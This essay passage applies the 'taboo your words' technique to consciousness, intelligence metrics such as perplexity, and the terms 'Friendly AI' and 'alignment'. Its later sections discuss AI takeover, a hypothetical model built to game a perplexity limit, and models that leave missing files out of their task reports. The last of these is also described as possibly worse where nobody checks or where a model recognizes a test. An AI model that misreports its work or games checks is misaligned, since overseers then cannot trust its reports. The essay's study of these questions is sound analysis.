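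This is the exception in Chalmers's third step, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", people barred from using it couldn't state a moral disagreement, but they could still have one. English has more moral words, but they also run out. A Kantian and a consequentialist may disagree about whether an act was right while agreeing about all its other features. If "right" is barred, they can restate the disagreement using "ought", but once that is barred too, they have few words left.

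Chalmers says that such a dispute has reached bedrock. A bedrock concept is so basic that nobody can clarify a substantive dispute about it in more basic terms. He thinks people can only rarely claim that a concept is bedrock. "Car" doesn't qualify, because two people who disagree about whether a vehicle is a car, but agree about everything else concerning it, are arguing about the word.

### Whether mice are conscious

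"Consciousness" is one of Chalmers's main candidates for a bedrock concept, though many arguments about it are plainly verbal. If one person says that flies are conscious and another says that only humans are, the first might mean that flies can tell things apart by sight, and the second that only humans reflect on their own thoughts. Banning the word would quickly resolve their dispute.

Suppose two people agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, but only one of them thinks mice are conscious. If they ban "conscious", they can switch to "phenomenally conscious", a philosopher's term for having subjective experience. If they ban that too, they can argue about whether mice "have experiences", or whether "there is something it is like to be a mouse". All of these phrases restate the original question. They could try asking whether mice "feel pain", but they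 would disagree only if feeling pain means more than reacting to an injury, and that brings back the idea they were trying to remove. Once they ban all these phrases, they may have no way to state their disagreement.

With "planet", Chalmers took this result as a sign of a verbal dispute. Here he thinks the two disputants have run out of words for their disagreement. He admits he has no foolproof way to tell the two cases apart. There is some evidence that a concept is bedrock if it resists analysis but is used in analyzing other concepts, or if nobody can find a more basic disagreement underneath. But this is a judgment about the concept, which people can't reach just by barring words.

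The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed. As Chalmers reports his view, once we have settled what a creature can discriminate, what it can report and whether it has thoughts about its own thoughts, no substantive question about its consciousness remains. On that view, the two people arguing about the mouse disagree only about a word, as Albert and Barry did. Chalmers thinks there is a further question, but he grants that the arguments for it are also arguments about which concepts are bedrock. So we would have to settle much of what philosophers dispute about consciousness before we could tell whether the dispute over mice is verbal.

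Cohnitz complains that bedrock lets philosophers "off the hook too easily", since they usually argue about fundamental notions. In an example he takes from Chalmers, humans see two apples on a table and count two objects, while Martians count three because they include the pair. Suppose each species has its own primitive concept of existence. Neither can restate its view in simpler terms, so the method would class their dispute as substantive, even though they may only mean different things by "exist". Cohnitz has logic and existence in mind, but the worry also applies to the mouse, because two people could mean different things by "experience" and have no way of finding out. Chalmers would say that they can share a bedrock concept and still apply it to very different creatures. It's hard to see what evidence would settle this.

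### Whether the word has a settled meaning

Another diagnosis is that nobody has ever fixed what "conscious" requires. Brown and Papineau apply it, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, to two groups who agree that everything in the concrete world is physical. Illusionists say consciousness would have to be non-physical, so it doesn't exist. A posteriori physicalists say conscious states are physical states, much as lightning turned out to be an electric discharge.

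Brown and Papineau compare this to two episodes in the history of science. Physicists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and when they found no fluid, they concluded that caloric didn't exist. Astronomers once believed that stars were fixed in rotating spheres, and when they gave up the spheres, they still believed in stars. Brown and Papineau think both groups could have decided differently. Physicists, for example, could have said that caloric was a kind of motion. While everyone believed in the fluid, nobody had needed to decide whether being a fluid was part of what "caloric" meant. Similarly, people who assumed that minds weren't physical never had to decide whether "conscious" implied this. The illusionists and their opponents now have to choose what the word means, and there is nothing further to discover.

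This is persuasive about those two groups, because they already agree about what exists. It doesn't cover dualists, who think that the physical facts leave something out. Brown and Papineau accept that real questions remain, and they try to ask them without the word. One is whether an exact physical duplicate of a person would be a duplicate in every respect. This fits Chalmers's second step well, since dualists and physicalists disagree about the answer and the question contains no word for experience. The other is whether Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white room, learns about a new feature of reality when she first sees red. This works less well, because "sees" belongs to the same family of words as "conscious".

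So part of the dispute about consciousness can survive a complete ban, but the part about the mouse can't, or at least not this way, because two physicalists could agree about duplicates and still disagree about mice. Brown and Papineau say their argument doesn't make it indeterminate whether cats are conscious, though the word might turn out to be vague about cats or shrimps for other reasons.

### What Yudkowsky's rule assumes

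Yudkowsky's rule is to replace a word with outward observables and interior mechanisms. Chalmers puts no such limit on S′, the sentence the two sides still disagree about once the word is banned. The limit does little harm when people are arguing about a tree. But Dennett can state everything he believes about a mouse in those terms, while anyone who thinks experience is something beyond observables and mechanisms can't. If the rule is used to decide what counts as a real disagreement, it assumes Dennett's view from the start.

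One reader of *Taboo Your Words* complained that Barry's "auditory experiences" refers to qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and then jokingly replaced "qualia" with something "incommunicable except by experience". The replacement avoids the word but names neither an observable nor a mechanism. The commenter who had brought up Arne Naess noticed a conflict between Yudkowsky and Chalmers, whose bedrock words look like the single handles that Yudkowsky forbids.

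One could defend the rule with Yudkowsky's egg factory, where a worker who knows everything about an egg still feels like asking whether it is really a blegg. If "conscious" works like "blegg", our feeling that a question about the mouse remains is a fact about our brains, and we should ignore it. A weak point in the comparison is that the worker can't detect anything about the egg besides its features, whereas most people believe they can tell they are having experiences without knowing anything about the mechanism. Illusionists think this belief is mistaken. They may be right, but they need to argue for this rather than rely on a rule about vocabulary.

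### The same question about a computer

Brown and Papineau quote the philosopher Georges Rey, who separates a weak sense of "conscious" from a strong one. Rey considers a desktop computer that is conscious in the weak sense, and finds it virtually impossible to imagine what further physical condition it would have to meet to be conscious in the strong sense.

An argument about whether a chatbot is conscious can be divided in much the same way. Without the word, two people can ask whether the chatbot's reports about itself match what happens inside the program, and whether it would still describe feelings if its developers had removed every human description of feelings from its training text. These questions are difficult, but they are about what can be observed and how the program works, and some disputes may be about nothing else. If the two people agree on all the answers but still disagree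 about whether there is something it is like to be the chatbot, they are in the same position as the people arguing about the mouse.

They can also ask how anyone should treat it, as Brown and Papineau ask, without mentioning free will, whether people deserve blame. The question "Is it wrong to delete it?" doesn't contain the word "conscious", but many people would want to know whether it can suffer before they answered. By "suffer", they would mean something other than producing the word "ouch".

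## What the technique does to "intelligence" and "alignment"

People have dozens of definitions of "intelligence" and seldom mention which one they mean. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky imagined asking a group of self-styled futurists whether Artificial Intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He guessed that at least half would say yes and shake hands on their consensus. If they then had to describe what they expected to see, without using "Artificial Intelligence", "computers" or "think", they might find that they expected quite different things.

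He wrote this in 2008, so the thirty years end in 2038. Suppose one futurist meant a program that answers questions in fluent English, and another meant a machine that can do any job a person can. The first could have counted the prediction as fulfilled years ago, while the second still could not. If both had only said "AI", they could now argue about whether they had been right.

### Replacing the word with a formula

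Yudkowsky also pointed his readers to a list of 71 definitions of "intelligence" that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had compiled. Legg and Marcus Hutter published the collection in 2007. They thought most of the definitions came down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned that into an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

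The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and simpler environments count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weighted sum of these rewards, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

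The formula contains no words for aspects of mind, and it gives people something definite to disagree about. A chess program gets no reward in almost every environment except chess, so it scores low however well it plays. But nobody can calculate Υ, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program, and the answer also depends on the programming language. Under Yudkowsky's rule about mathematics, a critic can also ask what counts as reward in V, which is obvious in chess but is most of what people would have to settle for an AI that runs a hospital.

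### A new name and a number for "superintelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, it directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI", but leaves the legal definitions unchanged for now. Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

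Trump's ban on a word was nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's technique, because he supplied a new label at once and left the description for later. His explanation was "It's not artificial, it's super". In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI".

AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that exceeds human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Trump uses the word broadly enough that, in his sense, those limits could apply to a spam filter. He also said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people should be a little careful. Because they use the same word, a listener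 might conclude that he and OpenAI were worried about the same thing.

OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested how to measure progress without the word. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

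log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

Replacing "intelligence" with log-perplexity makes changes in the rate of progress visible. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at OpenAI's figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. "Models are getting more intelligent" was true in both periods, so it doesn't describe the acceleration. Such numbers can also serve as limits. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain values until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

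The number's main omission is the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. He called perplexity an excellent research tool, but argued that as the basis for a limit it misses much of what makes models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same score for predicting text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also hardly differ on OpenAI's graph, though they came out almost three years apart.

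The test text also came from OpenAI's own codebase, so strictly speaking, the graph shows how well each model predicts OpenAI's code. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A developer who accepts a limit therefore doesn't know what a model at that limit could do.

A company could also cheat a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never outputs the letter "Z". The model gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity is infinite and it satisfies any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. A number can replace the goal it stands for as easily as a phrase can, as when Yudkowsky's student met the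 goal of "getting an education" by sitting in class.

Pachocki and Kaplan agree on more than this exchange suggests, since Pachocki's own list of difficulties included progress outside the first stage of training. The open question is how far developers could get if they stopped improving the number. Larsen and colleagues think today's models may already predict text well enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the limit wouldn't hold back progress for long, though they would still welcome it alongside other measures. All of them can argue about this prediction without using the word "intelligence".

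### "Friendly AI" without "Friendly"

Yudkowsky called the kind of AI he wanted "Friendly AI". In the comments on *Taboo Your Words*, a reader called PK asked someone to explain Friendly AI without using "Friendly" or its synonyms, to test the technique on a useful question.

Michael Vassar thought this was easy. He described an optimization process that steers the universe towards "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration". PK accepted "optimization process" and "human" but banned "shared", "strong", "attractor", "high-level", "reflective" and "aspiration". Julian Morrison offered a search for the reality in which humans "best prosper", and PK banned "best" and "prosper". Richard Hollerith wrote a long paragraph about a vast inquiry into the future humans would create if they could avoid circumstances "no serious sane human observer" would want them to endure. He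 said he had avoided "desire", "want" and "volition", but the paragraph contains "want". PK asked what a serious sane human observer was.

Yudkowsky told PK that this was exactly the right way to use the technique. Each answer had broken his rule against new labels, and he said Hollerith's moved a "protean opaque single thing" from one box to another.

PK then asked Yudkowsky for his definition. He replied that he could define "Friendly" without synonyms, but that earlier attempts to explain the idea had failed because people lacked the groundwork. "Taboo isn't magic," he wrote, and it can't be used to teach calculus to someone who hasn't learned algebra. PK accepted this as a reason the explanation hadn't come yet, but not as a reason to be impressed by it. That seems right, because a listener can't use the technique to distinguish an explanation that takes months from no explanation at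 all.

PK's own idea of a Friendly AI was "something along the lines of 'obey me'". Yudkowsky asked whether PK would want Archimedes to have had such a machine. Another commenter observed that someone who wants an obedient AI to do what they actually mean will have to play Taboo anyway.

A later reader, Normal_Anomaly, replaced "shared strong attractors" in Vassar's answer with goals that more than some percentage of humans would have at "reflective equilibrium". She defined this as a state in which, among other things, an agent can't raise its expected utility by changing its utility function, the function that scores outcomes by how much the agent values them. Someone pointed out that an agent could always do that by adding a constant to every score, so she specified that the agent must judge the change by its current scores. This small correction was possible only because she had replaced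 "attractors" with a more precise definition.

Drawing on PK's game, Yudkowsky wrote that words like "moral" and "wise" are fine for people, but a programmer has to break them down into ones and zeroes. He concluded that "the whole art of AGI" is, in a sense, playing Taboo with every word for an aspect of mind.

Developers went on to build AI without first having to define "understand" for the machine. As Pachocki describes it, they train a predictor on a huge body of data and then harness the resulting intelligence. Yudkowsky's remark holds up better as advice for testing a finished model, because a person who wants to know whether the model is honest still has to write down what an honest model would do.

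### Four definitions and a change of name

Four years after PK's question, the term "Friendly AI" was no clearer. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found, had written that "Friendly AI may be incoherent and impossible". Hallquist (2012), in *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”*, tried to find out what that meant by replacing the term with definitions. The institute's website defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity, and Hallquist doubted that Muehlhauser thought that idea was incoherent.

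Hallquist found three more definitions in papers by Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and their colleagues:

- an AI "created with specified motivations"
- AI systems "designed to be of low risk"
- an AI with "a stable, desirable utility function"

The paper with the "low risk" definition also argued that anyone who could design a friendly Oracle AI, which only answers questions, could probably design a friendly AI without that restriction. Hallquist pointed out that this doesn't follow if "friendly" means "low risk". It makes sense only if the word means having a safe utility function. Hallquist worried that people might slide from a broad definition to a narrow one, and so never argue that the narrow approach was the right one.

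Muehlhauser replied with an example in which the only way to get a beneficial superintelligence is to combine and extrapolate human values, and nobody can ever make sense of what that means. Friendly AI would then be impossible because the idea was confused. The worry is coherent, but it concerns one method of building a beneficial AI. The original sentence didn't mention a method, so the reply supports Hallquist's complaint more than it answers it.

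One commenter thought that full clarity was too much to ask, because anyone who knew exactly what "Friendly AI" meant would already have its source code. Others replied that knowing what an algorithm should do is different from knowing the algorithm. A person can check that a list is in alphabetical order without knowing how to write a sorting program. Tabooing a word only requires the first kind of knowledge.

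Researchers later replaced the term "Friendly AI" with "alignment". *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 essay by the LessWrong contributor plex, tentatively traces the newer term to the computer scientist Stuart Russell in about 2014. One commenter on the essay called the switch from "Friendly AI" a mistake that had encouraged small, local solutions. Another agreed that "alignment" had this drawback, but expected that people would have watered down "Friendly" too, or confused it with the word's ordinary meaning.

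The new name certainly didn't bring agreement. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization, listed six problems that people call "the Alignment Problem":

1. preventing AI agents from taking over
2. making an AI's information processing intelligible to people
3. getting AI to solve the problems that users or designers specify
4. making sure that AI strengthens human agency and doesn't erode it
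5. getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function
6. making sure that AI leads to good outcomes for society in the long term

Numbering the two senses of "sound" ended that argument, but numbering these six problems doesn't end this one, because people have theories about how they are connected. Many mainstream researchers count progress on the third problem as alignment work, while researchers who worry most about takeover often dismiss it as ordinary product improvement with a safety label. Grietzer wants both groups to state how they think progress on the third problem affects the first, which is a substantive question they can ask without the word "alignment".

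Grietzer also doubts that solving the fifth problem would solve the others. People treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends care about, so learning someone's values may not be necessary for behaving safely. An AI could also understand human values perfectly without caring about them.

### Whether "reward" carries an argument

Alex Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) argues that the problem goes beyond names for the goal, and that much of the case for AI accidents rests on "subtle word games" with technical terms. In reinforcement learning, for instance, "reward" is a number that the training algorithm uses to make some behavior more likely in future. But the word's everyday meaning suggests something the AI wants. A reader may then accept that a powerful AI would seize control to get more reward, without noticing that nobody has argued that the AI wants it.

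Commenters mostly agreed that such words mislead people. One commenter denied that the case for AI risk depends on these words, and tested this on Ajeya Cotra's argument for AI takeover. The commenter wrote that the argument still holds if "reward" is replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner disagreed, arguing that without the word, Cotra would find it harder to justify singling out particular guesses about an AI's long-term goals.

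The substitution removes the suggestive word, but an AI could still come to pursue whatever training had reinforced, or it could keep the habits it learned without pursuing that at all. Which one happens depends on how training works, whichever word we use. Turner's charge is therefore too strong as a general verdict on the case for risk, though it's a good reason to reread any particular argument with the word removed.

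Another commenter thought long replacement phrases made arguments too hard to follow and preferred to ask for one typical example, such as an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. A skeptic can then ask what it would take for a real AI to "want" that. A third commenter worried that careful substitutes for words like "optimal" give the false impression that researchers understand minds.

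### Products and superintelligence

Plex's essay separates two uses of "alignment" that are easy to confuse. "Product alignment" means that an AI does approximately what people ask in practice. "Superintelligence alignment" means knowing how to build minds that would still be safe if they became far more capable than humans. Companies have good reasons to work on product alignment, since it makes their products more useful and they can test it by experiment. Plex complains that people hear about progress on product alignment and relax about superintelligence.

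Both senses can appear in one text. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher adapted from an internal document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". This is consistent with the title because the word has changed sense, but readers have to notice the change themselves. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines a solution without assuming that the AI systems are "aligned" in the sense of sharing our values.

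Plex's two phrases are still labels, and a commenter disputed one of the tests plex attached to them. By that test, a system isn't aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks the safeguards of other AIs. The commenter argued that a well-meaning AI might write such code to help researchers defend against it. Plex replied that the standard may look unreasonable now but will be necessary once AI is strong enough to destroy everything.

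Another commenter proposed the terms "local" and "asymptotic" alignment. Local alignment holds within a known range of situations. Asymptotic alignment means there is reason to be confident that uncertainty about the system's alignment shrinks as the system does more work. Plex agreed that these terms were more precise and added a note to the essay recommending them. But the definition of asymptotic alignment contains the word "alignment", so PK would have had another question about what that word means.

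One reader asked for evidence that current methods would fail on more capable models, and another asked for evidence that they would succeed. The two readers can drop the word "alignment" and still disagree about what will happen and about who has to prove their case before companies go ahead.

### Is GPT-6.2 Astra better aligned than its predecessor?

Suppose Albert says GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is better aligned than GPT-6 Astra, and Barry disagrees. Both have read OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Albert is thinking of the simulated workplace tasks, in which the new model took fewer improper actions. Barry is thinking of two tests in which it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

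If they ban "aligned", "safer" and "better behaved", each can accept the other's description without deciding whether alignment really means avoiding improper actions or reporting obstacles. They may also need to ban "improper", since Barry might think that leaving a missing file out of a report is improper too.

They could still disagree about which model to use, but the choice depends on the job, and they may well agree once they have specified it. If the model doesn't mention a missing file, a programmer who checks every result loses little, but a manager who lets it work overnight and acts on its summary could lose a lot.

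Albert and Barry still disagree about what future models will do. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Albert might take this as a sign that developers can train them away. Barry might suspect that training favors reports that look complete, and expect more capable models to leave out more when nobody can check. They can test this by giving the next model a long task, removing a file it needs, telling it nothing about reporting problems, and counting how often its final report mentions the missing file. Albert expects the count to be higher than for the current model, and Barry expects it to be lower.

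The experiment works for a model whose reports people can check. Plex worries about a far more capable model, which might mention the file because it recognized the test. Albert and Barry can also describe that case without the word "aligned", but they couldn't use this experiment to find out who was right.
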